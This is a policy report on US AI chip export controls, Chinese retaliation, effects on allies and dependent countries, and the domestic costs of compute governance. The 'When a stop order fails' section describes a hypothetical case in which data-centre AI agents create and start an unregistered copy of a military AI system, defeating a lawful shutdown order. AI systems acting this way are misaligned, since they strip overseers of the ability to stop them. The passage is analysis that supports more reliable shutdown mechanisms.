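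### Studies of Chinese companies

Several economists have tried to measure how American restrictions affect Chinese innovation. Most use a method called *difference-in-differences*, which compares changes at restricted companies with changes at similar unrestricted ones. If restricted companies went from 100 patents a year to 150 and the others from 100 to 130, the estimated effect would be 20 more patents a year.

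Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, applied this method to companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. They found that companies filed significantly more patents and invested more in research after the United States added them to the Entity List. The effect was concentrated in companies facing strong competition and high production costs. This supports the critics, but the data end less than three months after the October 2022 controls, and the Entity List also covers many companies that have nothing to do with AI chips.

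Other researchers have found the opposite, that sanctions reduced the number and quality of targeted companies' patents, mainly because the companies lost American collaborators. *The Impact of the Trade War* (2024) found no significant effect of sanctions on Chinese innovation, although American tariffs on Chinese goods did reduce it. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared fields of technology instead of companies. In the affected fields, Chinese patent applications in the United States fell by 9% to 40% relative to Chinese applications at the European and international patent offices. This drop may only mean that Chinese companies had less reason to patent inventions in a market they were losing.

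Patents are a poor measure of chip production because a company can file many without improving its yield, and Chinese officials have often rewarded companies for filing them. Comparing companies on the Entity List with other companies can also mislead, because American officials list the ones that worry them, and those may already be growing faster than their competitors.

The list may also affect the comparison group. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, by Liu, Ruan and Zheng, examines sanctioned companies' suppliers and competitors as well as the companies themselves. If an unlisted competitor also spends more on research because it fears being listed next, a simple comparison will understate the list's effect.

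There is less research on how export controls affect Chinese companies' finances than on how they affect patents. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa wrote in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (January 2026) that little evidence existed on the finances of restricted companies. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) uses a model to estimate who would gain if the United States stopped all semiconductor sales to China. American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, and mainland Chinese companies would gain only about $9 billion. Most of the rest would go to South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan. Long opposes broad controls, yet these figures suggest that Chinese companies would gain little of the lost business at first. However, the model covers every kind of chip, and China has few other foreign suppliers for advanced AI chips.

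### What would have happened otherwise

None of these studies can show how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rules, and demand for AI chips rose sharply worldwide, so Huawei would probably have sold more AI chips even if Nvidia had been free to compete. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports a correlation between the controls and faster Chinese chip production, and the timing doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

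A good way to test whether export controls speed up China's chip industry would be to compare restricted products with ones that officials nearly restricted. Researchers have such a comparison for an older set of American controls, because officials targeted 77 categories of goods and then removed 18. They have none for AI chips, because BIS restricted all the powerful ones together. People can therefore interpret the same event in opposite ways. When Huawei released phones with advanced Chinese-made chips, Beijing presented them as proof that China was overcoming the controls, while American officials saw proof that the controls were working (CEPA's *US-China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*).

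The controls probably give Chinese chipmakers customers, subsidies and help with their software, but they also deprive them of machines, memory and access to TSMC. So far, the harm looks larger than the benefit. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand can't raise its output much until its suppliers expand. With foreign memory and TSMC's factories, it could almost certainly make more and better chips. The balance could change by the 2030s if CXMT's expansion succeeds and China learns to build the machines it can't buy.

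## Costs abroad: retaliation, allies and dependent countries

China can't yet make the best AI chips, but it refines most of the world's supply of several metals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Within a year of the October 2022 chip controls, it had begun restricting exports of some of these metals. The dispute has also harmed other countries. Some have lost sales to Chinese buyers, and some now need American permission to equip their own data centres.

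### Retaliation with metals

In July 2023, a few days after the Netherlands published its licence rules for immersion lithography machines, China announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. Manufacturers use both metals in semiconductor components, optical systems and telecommunications equipment, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). China produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium.

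China responded more directly in December 2024. A day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. It also said it would in principle stop sending the United States dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials.

China then restricted exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. It refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). From April 2025 it required export licences for seven of the metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into strong magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. This time China was responding to new American tariffs rather than chip controls. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it was short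 of magnets. When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to a deal on magnets. If he was right, Chinese pressure had weakened the chip controls.

The largest escalation began on 30 September 2025, when BIS published its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm they owned at least half of. In October China added five more rare earths to its list and claimed authority over foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths. This was nearly a copy of the American foreign direct product rule. A company outside China could have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of a product's value. China planned to review exports for advanced chipmaking case by case.

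Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea soon afterwards, and China paused the October measures for a year, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) recounts. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period. Both pauses were due to end in November 2026. BIS extended its own to 10 January 2027 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and China chose the same date. The Chinese measures stood as follows at the start of December 2026:

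| Chinese measure | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Near-ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US, with stricter checks on graphite | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 US organisations | April 2025 | Suspended for two months from 10 November 2026 |
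| Controls on five more rare earths and on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) gives the military ban's status, and People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the date for gallium. Exporters to the 16 organisations still have to apply for licences during the suspension, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

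DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the truce. The suspension is the best evidence that retaliation worked, but the two governments were also bargaining over tariffs, so nobody can say how much of the concession was due to the metals. While the rule is suspended, a listed Chinese company can still use an unlisted subsidiary to buy many goods that it can't buy itself, although the headquarters test still covers advanced AI chips.

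### Why the target can strike back

Chip production depends on every stage of the supply chain. If one country controls the lithography machines and another controls a metal used in chips or in the machines that make them, either country can stop production, even if the metal costs very little compared with the chip.

Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponised interdependence applies to China as well as the United States. China became a hub for refining because other countries gave up the work, which is polluting and earns thin profits. Under the theory, a state also needs a domestic institution that can make companies obey, and China gained one when it passed an Export Control Law in 2020. China had no comparable hub in finance or on the internet, but with physical goods each side depends on the other for something.

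The harm from a cutoff depends on how long stocks last and how long it takes to replace the supply. Huawei could draw on stockpiled foreign memory chips for more than a year after the American restrictions. Carmakers had much smaller stocks of magnets, so China's licensing requirements affected them within weeks.

Using a chokepoint also encourages others to replace it, whether it is Chinese metals or American chips. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Rare-earth ore exists in many countries, and a refinery is probably easier to copy than an EUV machine, so China's advantage may disappear sooner than ASML's. Meanwhile, short suspensions of its restrictions let China keep the threat without causing its customers a shortage every year. The American suspension of the Affiliates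 Rule likewise keeps that rule available as a threat.

If Congress passes the MATCH Act's restrictions on chipmaking equipment in December 2026, China could respond in January just by letting its suspensions lapse.

### Allies

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 allowed some friendly countries to buy unlimited American chips and capped sales to others. Ten members of the European Union were exempt, while the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, faced caps. The split was hard to reconcile with the EU's single market, in which goods move freely between members. The European Commission objected publicly on the day of the announcement, saying that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO ally that spends heavily on American weapons, also complained.

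The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The firm doesn't say how much the foreign protests influenced the decision, and Nvidia's opposition may have mattered more. But the caps had already offended several governments, even though they never limited a shipment.

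The Netherlands has faced American pressure for longer than any other ally. The United States lobbied the Dutch government before it refused to renew an EUV export licence for ASML in 2019, and again before it introduced licence rules for the company's immersion machines in 2023. In October 2023 the United States used its own law to restrict two further models. The Dutch took over the licensing of those models a year later and kept the restriction.

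The MATCH Act would repeat this on a larger scale. A fifth of ASML's revenue comes from China, which is around €1.5 billion a quarter at its sales rate in the third quarter of 2025, though the Act would stop only some of it. American toolmakers have already lost comparable sales, so the United States can argue that it is asking the Netherlands to bear a cost it already bears itself, but the Dutch would bear it for a policy they didn't write.

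China also retaliated against the Netherlands. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, makes simple chips that cost a few cents each. Its parent was on the US Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule put Nexperia at risk of restrictions too. American officials had told the Dutch that the company would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, saying that it was acting because of poor governance and not American pressure. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and Honda had to cut production in North America because it was short of parts.

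### The countries added in November 2026

The November 2026 rule on remote access requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The day after BIS announced the rule, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company in the sector, fell by as much as 19.35%, according to a local newspaper cited in EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). A one-day fall is better evidence of investors' fears than of lost business.

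Malaysia's government told data centres to comply, while companies needed clearer guidance on how, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim then accepted American conditions on American companies but rejected any that would stop Chinese or other investors from making chips in Malaysia for their own markets. He said the American condition was that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. The November rule has no such requirement, since it covers chips going into Malaysian data centres, so Anwar may have been talking about the wider trade negotiations.

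Five days later Anwar sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the impact, saying that tens of thousands of workers could be affected. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he had also begun discussions with Singapore, might raise it with Indonesia's president, and hoped Southeast Asian countries would take a common position. Together they would have more influence than Malaysia alone, but they also compete with one another for data centres.

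Singapore was more concerned about its reputation. A government spokesperson called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Two ministries said they were studying the details (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026).

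In Brazil the main complaint was unequal treatment. A Brazilian university or cloud company now has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor in São Paulo only needs its supplier to file reports. The software industry association ABES warned that the rule could raise costs and discourage investment (Lucas 2026, *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA*). The rule could also affect the federal government's planned purchase of a supercomputer (Queiroz 2026, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*).

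BIS doesn't explain why it considers Brazil a diversion risk. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where developers are building a data centre for TikTok. If so, one company's choice of customer is affecting Brazilian universities' access to AI chips.

### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

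Most countries have never had a dispute with BIS, because they have few AI chips. For *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Bóxī Wú and Zoe Hawkins recorded which AI chips customers could rent in each place where the largest cloud companies offer computing to the public. They sorted countries into three groups. *Compute North* countries host chips suitable for training advanced models. *Compute South* countries host only chips better suited to running finished models. *Compute Desert* countries host no public cloud AI chips at all.

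The groups matter for governance because a state can most easily regulate what is on its own territory. A Compute North country could require a data centre to report a large training run or refuse to host one. A Compute South country could set conditions on how companies run models there, but would have no training runs to inspect. A Compute Desert country that uses AI must rely on computing that other governments regulate.

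The census recorded the types of chip available in public clouds, so a country with one small site can fall into the same group as one with dozens. It left out government supercomputers and data centres that companies keep for their own use. It also grouped countries by where data centres are located, which can make a country look more independent than it is, because the United States also has a claim on data centres run by American companies.

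### Who runs the data centres

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined this second kind of dependence in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* In the second and third quarters of 2024, they used an AI search tool to look for computing projects in 193 countries and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion, and recorded who operated, paid for, built and supplied each one. Few projects disclosed their computing capacity, so they used investment as a rough proxy for it.

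| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic companies (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Companies from other foreign countries | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five of the projects, but those projects account for nearly half of the investment. They also financed, owned or supplied hardware for others, and in total had a part in 93% of AI investment. Every AI project that disclosed its graphics processors used American designs.

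Richardson and colleagues also estimated how much of the world's computing the United States could claim legal authority over, using

R = h + (1 − h) × o

where h is the share of capacity located in the United States and o is the share elsewhere that American companies operate. With h at 54% and o at 48%, R is about 76%. The 54% comes from Synergy Research Group's count of hyperscale data centres, so it leaves out many smaller sites.

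The formula treats all unknown operators as non-American, which could change the result a lot. If American companies ran the same share of the investment with unknown operators as they do of the rest, o would be 75% and R would be close to 90%. On the other hand, the researchers found little information about China, where most data centres have Chinese operators. Their search question also asked about partnerships with large companies, which may have brought in more American projects than a neutral question would. The 76% figure is therefore a rough guide, as the researchers say.

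A legal claim is also weaker than control. Several governments can claim authority over the same building, and Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States will have to negotiate with host countries before using operators this way. They still rank operators as perhaps Washington's second most far-reaching means of influencing AI abroad, after chip export controls. The two reinforce each other under the November rule. The rule makes it easier for American companies than for local ones to bring chips into Brazil or Malaysia, so it will probably raise the share of computing there that American companies run.

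### Building sovereign capacity

Many governments have responded by planning their own computing capacity. Canada has a Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, and the African Union's declaration on AI includes computing infrastructure. Europe has one of the largest plans. At a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. She put the cost of the wider goal of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more, according to Xinhua.

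If half of the €30 billion went on server racks at about $50,000 a chip, it would buy around 340,000 chips, or roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The gigafactories would give European researchers and companies far more computing power than they have now, but still less than American laboratories have. With today's suppliers, most of the money for chips would go to Nvidia or another designer whose chips TSMC makes.

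Vendors have an interest in encouraging such plans. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, describe how companies now sell "sovereign" clouds, models and AI factories to governments, which lets the sellers decide what sovereignty means. They compare this with the oil concessions of the twentieth century, when Western companies controlled production on Middle Eastern land. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the oil companies came to extract a resource and the AI companies say they are supplying one. Even so, a government that owns a data centre can still rely on a foreign company for its chips, software and repairs.

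Owning chips leaves a country less dependent than renting them, though. A country that rents from an American cloud company can lose access in a day. If it owns its chips, an export ban stops new deliveries, but the chips it already has keep working for several years, which gives it time to negotiate or find another supplier. Some of the proposed controls inside chips would remove this advantage, since the exporting country could disable chips already sold by letting their licences expire.

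Local ownership also gives the host government first claim on computing power in a shortage, and makes it easier to keep hospital or military data away from foreign courts. A country can get these benefits without a domestic chip industry, and some aims of "sovereign AI" don't require a large data centre either. South Korean developers began work on national models partly because OpenAI's GPT-4 had generated text describing islands that South Korea governs as disputed territory. Training a modest model on local material may be enough to address a problem like that.

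Countries face physical obstacles as well as financial ones. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, separates legal sovereignty, meaning ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to run the systems. Cruzes, an engineer at a maker of network equipment, argues that weak grids, scarce water and poor connections will keep some countries from training large models even if they own the hardware. In the review of 775 projects, 12% overall had reported serious setbacks such as delays or cancellations, compared with 25% in France and the Netherlands and 30% in Malaysia.

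Buying Chinese chips would diversify a country's suppliers, but Huawei couldn't meet demand in China in 2026. Switching to Chinese chips would also replace dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing, which has imposed its own export controls on rare earths.

### The defenders' replies

Defenders of chip controls can argue that the damage abroad has been smaller than critics feared. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, roughly a hundredth of 1% of its annual output. China doesn't answer every new control with one of its own: it extended its suspension of the gallium restrictions on 24 November 2026, eight days after BIS announced the remote access rule. Rare earths are a more serious concern because the magnets made from them go into so many products. The United States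 has not yet faced the October 2025 controls in full, and the estimate for gallium and germanium doesn't include their cost.

A second reply is that dependence gives partners a reason to cooperate. Malaysia objected to the November rule but told its data centres to follow it. The Straits Times also reported that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of Nvidia's buyers so that it could enforce the curbs. Anwar said of the American conditions that "we have no other choice if we want to advance" the country's semiconductor and electronics industries. But a government that cooperates because it has no choice has a strong reason to look for other suppliers, so the United States may lose orders years later.

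Washington can also offer access to chips as a reward. In 2024 the Emirati AI company G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and reduce its Chinese ties when it accepted a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips to G42 and the same number to the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting conditions. A month later the State Department official Jacob Helberg presented Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains, as a way for "aligned partners" to build AI together.

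This is probably the strongest reply, since a customer that values continued access has a reason to guard its chips. But the customer has to know how to earn that access and believe that it will last. Between January 2025 and November 2026 the United States announced worldwide caps, dropped them, and then singled out five countries for licences. Brazil could bargain more easily if BIS told it what to change. Governments and companies can use their comments on the rule to ask BIS for such criteria.

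## Costs at home: concentrated power, privacy and lobbying

American developers can buy chips at home without an export licence, but they depend on the same few chipmakers and cloud companies as everyone else. Rules that work through those companies would give them and the officials who supervise them more power over who may build AI in the United States. Critics also worry that monitoring would expose trade secrets and weaken the chips, and that a company as rich as Nvidia can get the controls removed by lobbying.

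### Power over who may build AI

A cloud company can already cut off a customer for its own reasons, without a court order. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after a newspaper reported that the military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. Officials can also put pressure on a provider without passing a law or going to court. Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks in December 2010, shortly after a senator's staff contacted the company. Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service and denied that the government was the reason.

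Compute governance could turn this occasional power into a routine one. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that compute providers did not seem to be using their position for political ends but might in future. The researchers compared this position to the power social media companies have over speech.

A government might also come to prefer a concentrated industry, because five cloud companies are easier to supervise than five hundred. Some supporters of compute governance recommend more concentration. Barnett, for instance, wants small customers to rent from large data centres, and the draft treaty could move small clusters to bigger sites.

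### The concentration that already exists

Supporters reply that the industry was concentrated before anyone proposed to govern it. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index,

H = Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is each company's percentage share of the market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. The three makers of high-bandwidth memory, with 50%, 33% and 18% of their market, score about 3,900.

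*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, measures concentration at every stage with a single index. The scores are about 1,410 for cloud services, 4,174 for memory, 8,100 for packaging and the maximum for lithography. The study adds that merger review, the usual remedy for concentration, can't help at the stages with the highest scores. ASML, for example, has no rival in EUV lithography, so regulators have no merger between competitors to block.

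The supporters' reply is therefore strong for chipmaking but weaker for cloud services, which are much less concentrated now and so could become much more so. If the cost of new rules drove customers to the three largest cloud companies and raised their combined share from 61% to 80%, with their relative sizes unchanged, their contribution to the index would rise from about 1,300 to about 2,200.

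The OECD has found that developers of AI models keep overtaking one another and that prices have fallen, but it expects the risks from concentrated compute to grow. Jackson and Hogg (2025) report in *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* that enforcement in OECD countries has been limited so far, and that some partnerships between companies are too small for merger rules to cover. They suggest, among other things, that competition authorities should argue for public computing resources.

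Supporters also say that oversight could limit the power these companies already have. Without rules, a cloud company that sells its own models might delay a competitor's order and give no reason. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) discusses neutrality duties for companies that control access to AI infrastructure, which could make this kind of discrimination illegal. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* points out that a provider able to enforce export controls could also monitor a shared pool of compute, with penalties that increase for repeated violations.

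Oversight has this effect only if the law includes such duties. The November 2026 rule on remote access restricts which customers data centres may serve, but does not appear to protect customers that a provider unfairly turns away. Spreading compute more widely would also have dangers. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and much depends on whether people can challenge the decisions of those in control.

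### When a stop order fails

A government that relies on a provider to stop an AI system may find that the order doesn't work. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) examines how this could happen by accident as AI agents take over running data centres. In its example, civilian officials lawfully order a military AI system to stop. Five agents handle planning, scheduling, cyber defence, user identities and continuity of service. At the start, no agent can restart the system alone, but 10 of the 31 possible combinations of agents can.

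In the simplest case, the scheduling agent marks the system as critical and creates a standby copy. The stop order covers only copies that were registered when officials issued it, so it doesn't apply to the new one. The continuity agent then starts the copy. Each agent has followed its own rules, so reviewing the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Sahoo and Shenk worked through this example by hand for an invented system and report no experiment, so it does not show how often such failures would occur. They recommend that stop orders also cover copies, and that officials have an independent way to check that a system has stopped. They want providers to carry out lawful stops without having to judge domestic disputes, so the law would need to settle in advance who may give the order. They concede that more reliable stop orders strengthen whoever controls them, including a government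 that already dominates the courts and legislature.

### What monitoring could reveal

Leading developers increasingly keep the size of their training runs secret. Sastry and colleagues note that in some companies only a few employees know the details that a regulator might request. A leaked record could be very useful to a competitor. If it showed that a developer had used 32,000 H100s for 90 days, the competitor could estimate that the developer's next model had taken about 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and roughly how much it would cost to match.

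The OECD cites a finding by US Federal Trade Commission staff that partnerships with AI developers give cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that others can't get. These providers would therefore learn little new from having to report billing records. But the reports would put another copy of the information in a government database, where spies and competitors could try to steal it.

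Monitoring could also spread to customers who pose little danger. At 2024 prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $390 million. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year as the year before, the same run will cost about $105 million after five years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. A fixed threshold would cover a larger part of the economy as a result.

Better technology might reduce the conflict between monitoring and privacy. Sastry and colleagues describe systems that would show a regulator only whether a computation had followed the rules, perhaps as a single yes or no. Researchers on nuclear arms control have developed similar "information barriers", which let inspectors confirm that a warhead complies with an agreement without learning its secrets. The equivalent for AI chips still needs a lot of research. For now, governments can protect privacy best by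 asking for less information and covering fewer customers.

### Security weaknesses inside chips

Ball objects that a monitor inside a chip would be a security flaw required by law. The severity of the flaw would depend partly on the design, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares three. The first would spread thousands of small locks across the chip, each blocking an essential function unless it receives a valid licence. An attacker would have to defeat many locks, but no sealed enclosure would protect them. The second would put the controls in one sealed processor, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The third and cheapest would adapt counters already in Nvidia's H100. Engineers built these counters for debugging, and the chip's built-in software can access them, so they would probably be the easiest for a determined attacker to defeat.

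Remote shutdown adds another danger. If officials could switch off chips with a secret key, anyone who stole the key might be able to use it to switch off chips in banks and hospitals.

Suspicion alone can also hurt sales. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, about two weeks after the United States had agreed to let the company sell it in China again. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. No American law required tracking at the time, so the proposal alone gave Beijing a reason to question the chip. But China was also encouraging its companies to buy Chinese chips, so nobody can tell how many sales Nvidia lost to security concerns.

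### Safeguards

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards against misuse of compute governance. Current rules and proposals follow them unevenly:

| Safeguard | What it would involve | Rules and proposals in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out small-scale and non-AI computing | Cover only industrial quantities of data-centre AI chips | The November rule starts at about 760 H100s for certain foreign customers; the draft treaty would cover clusters of more than 16 |
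| Protect privacy | Collect little information, send it securely and limit who can see it | Applicants under the January rule must give BIS the names of certain remote users |
| Keep controls for harms that need prevention | Rely on later penalties for smaller harms | The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems |
| Review the rules often | Check thresholds and methods at least once a year | The main US chip threshold dates from October 2023 |
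| Limit officials' powers by law | Allow public comment and court review, protect whistleblowers, appoint internal inspectors and publish reports | The November rule took effect two months before the deadline for comments |

American export controls are particularly weak on the last safeguard. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before making rules, and from most court review of its decisions. These exemptions let BIS respond quickly to foreign threats, but they would be much harder to justify if the government used similar powers to decide which American companies could train AI models.

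The first safeguard, exempting consumer hardware, may also become harder to keep. If developers learn to train large models on many linked gaming chips, the rules won't cover them. Sastry and colleagues say governments may then have to rely more on other kinds of regulation instead of extending compute controls to personal computers.

### Few owners, well-funded lobbyists

A company that dominates a chokepoint has a lot to lose from controls and can afford to fight them. In May 2025 Nvidia said the new licence requirement for its H20 chip had forced it to take a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It also expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Jensen Huang described China as a $50 billion market now effectively closed to American companies.

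These are Nvidia's own estimates, and it had an interest in making the losses look large. They also leave out what Nvidia could earn by using scarce memory and packaging to make chips for other customers. Its revenue was still a record $46.7 billion in the quarter when it expected to lose $8 billion in sales.

Lobbying costs very little compared with these sums. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported in December 2026 that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped direct a campaign to preserve the industry's sales to China. He worked through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a longtime board member. The campaign cost nearly $10.5 million, or about 0.1% of the sales Nvidia had expected to lose in that quarter. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke to government officials several times a day, including Commerce Secretary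 Howard Lutnick.

Lobbying by Nvidia's Huang helped reverse the ban on the H20 in 2025, and later that year the company helped keep the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that in September 2026 the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the next defence bill, including the AI Overwatch Act. This time the House's final text included the AI Overwatch Act.

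The other large companies don't always share Nvidia's interests. Amazon and Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have favoured American buyers like them. Politics can also change quickly. In November 2026, MLex's *Nvidia scandal sparks renewed push for AI chip export controls* reported that Democrats, who were about to take control of Congress, were calling for more oversight of chip exports after allegations about Huang's personal conduct. But Huang returned as chief executive that month after President Trump vouched for him (Nash, 2026, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*).

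### Licences in exchange for revenue

The government can also use its power over licences to raise money. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. Critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that export control law forbids fees for licence applications. When Trump announced in December that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, he set the government's share at 25%.

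The arrangement that took effect on 15 January 2026 instead imposes a 25% tariff on imports of chips like the H200, except for chips that help build up the American technology industry (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). Nvidia must bring H200s into the United States for testing before sending them to China, so the government collects its share on import rather than export, which is probably easier to defend in court.

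If Nvidia imported a million H200s for China at a declared value of $25,000 each, the tariff would bring in $6.25 billion, about 33 times BIS's budget for 2025. Even a government with real security concerns would find it harder to refuse licences that brought in so much money.

Actual revenue may be much lower. Flanagan and colleagues cite reports that China would block most H200 imports, with exceptions for buyers such as research institutions. Nash cites documents showing that the Trump administration approved huge sales to Chinese companies, but the government collects no tariff on an approved sale until the chips arrive in the United States.

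The flat 25% charge doesn't vary with the chip or the buyer. An economist could defend it as a price for the security risk, but the right price would depend on both. If a particular sale would seriously help China's military, the payment doesn't prevent that.

Officials can also trade licences for concessions from other governments, as Lutnick suggested when he linked H20 sales to a deal on Chinese magnets. Such bargains may be worthwhile, but they make it harder to persuade the Netherlands or Japan that a control is essential to security, since Washington might grant an exception to it in a later deal.

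### Which costs come from the hardware?

Any strict AI law would create some of these problems. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that technology companies calling for regulation often help to shape it, and may end up with rules that keep out competitors. The risk is especially high in AI, where resources are concentrated and regulators know less than the companies. An industry body that licensed developers would face the same risk. Regulating AI companies directly could endanger trade secrets even more than regulating chips, since an auditor who examines unreleased models learns far more than an official who counts chips.

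Security flaws inside chips are a risk only when governments regulate AI through hardware, and they can avoid this risk by using registries and inspections instead. The tariff arrangement also depends on hardware, because it needs a physical product that crosses a border.

Controls on compute are also unusually broad. A ban on releasing one dangerous model leaves the developer free to sell its other products, but a developer that loses its chips may have to stop all its work, including safety research. A mistaken or politically motivated decision could therefore do much more damage, which makes a right of appeal more important than for most other AI rules.

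How easily lobbyists can weaken a policy depends more on how much discretion officials have than on hardware. Officials can bargain with licences they decide case by case, but not with exceptions to a fixed limit that only Congress can change. The AI Overwatch Act would take some of this discretion away from the president for at least 18 months. But a fixed limit is harder to update, which is a drawback because chips improve quickly.
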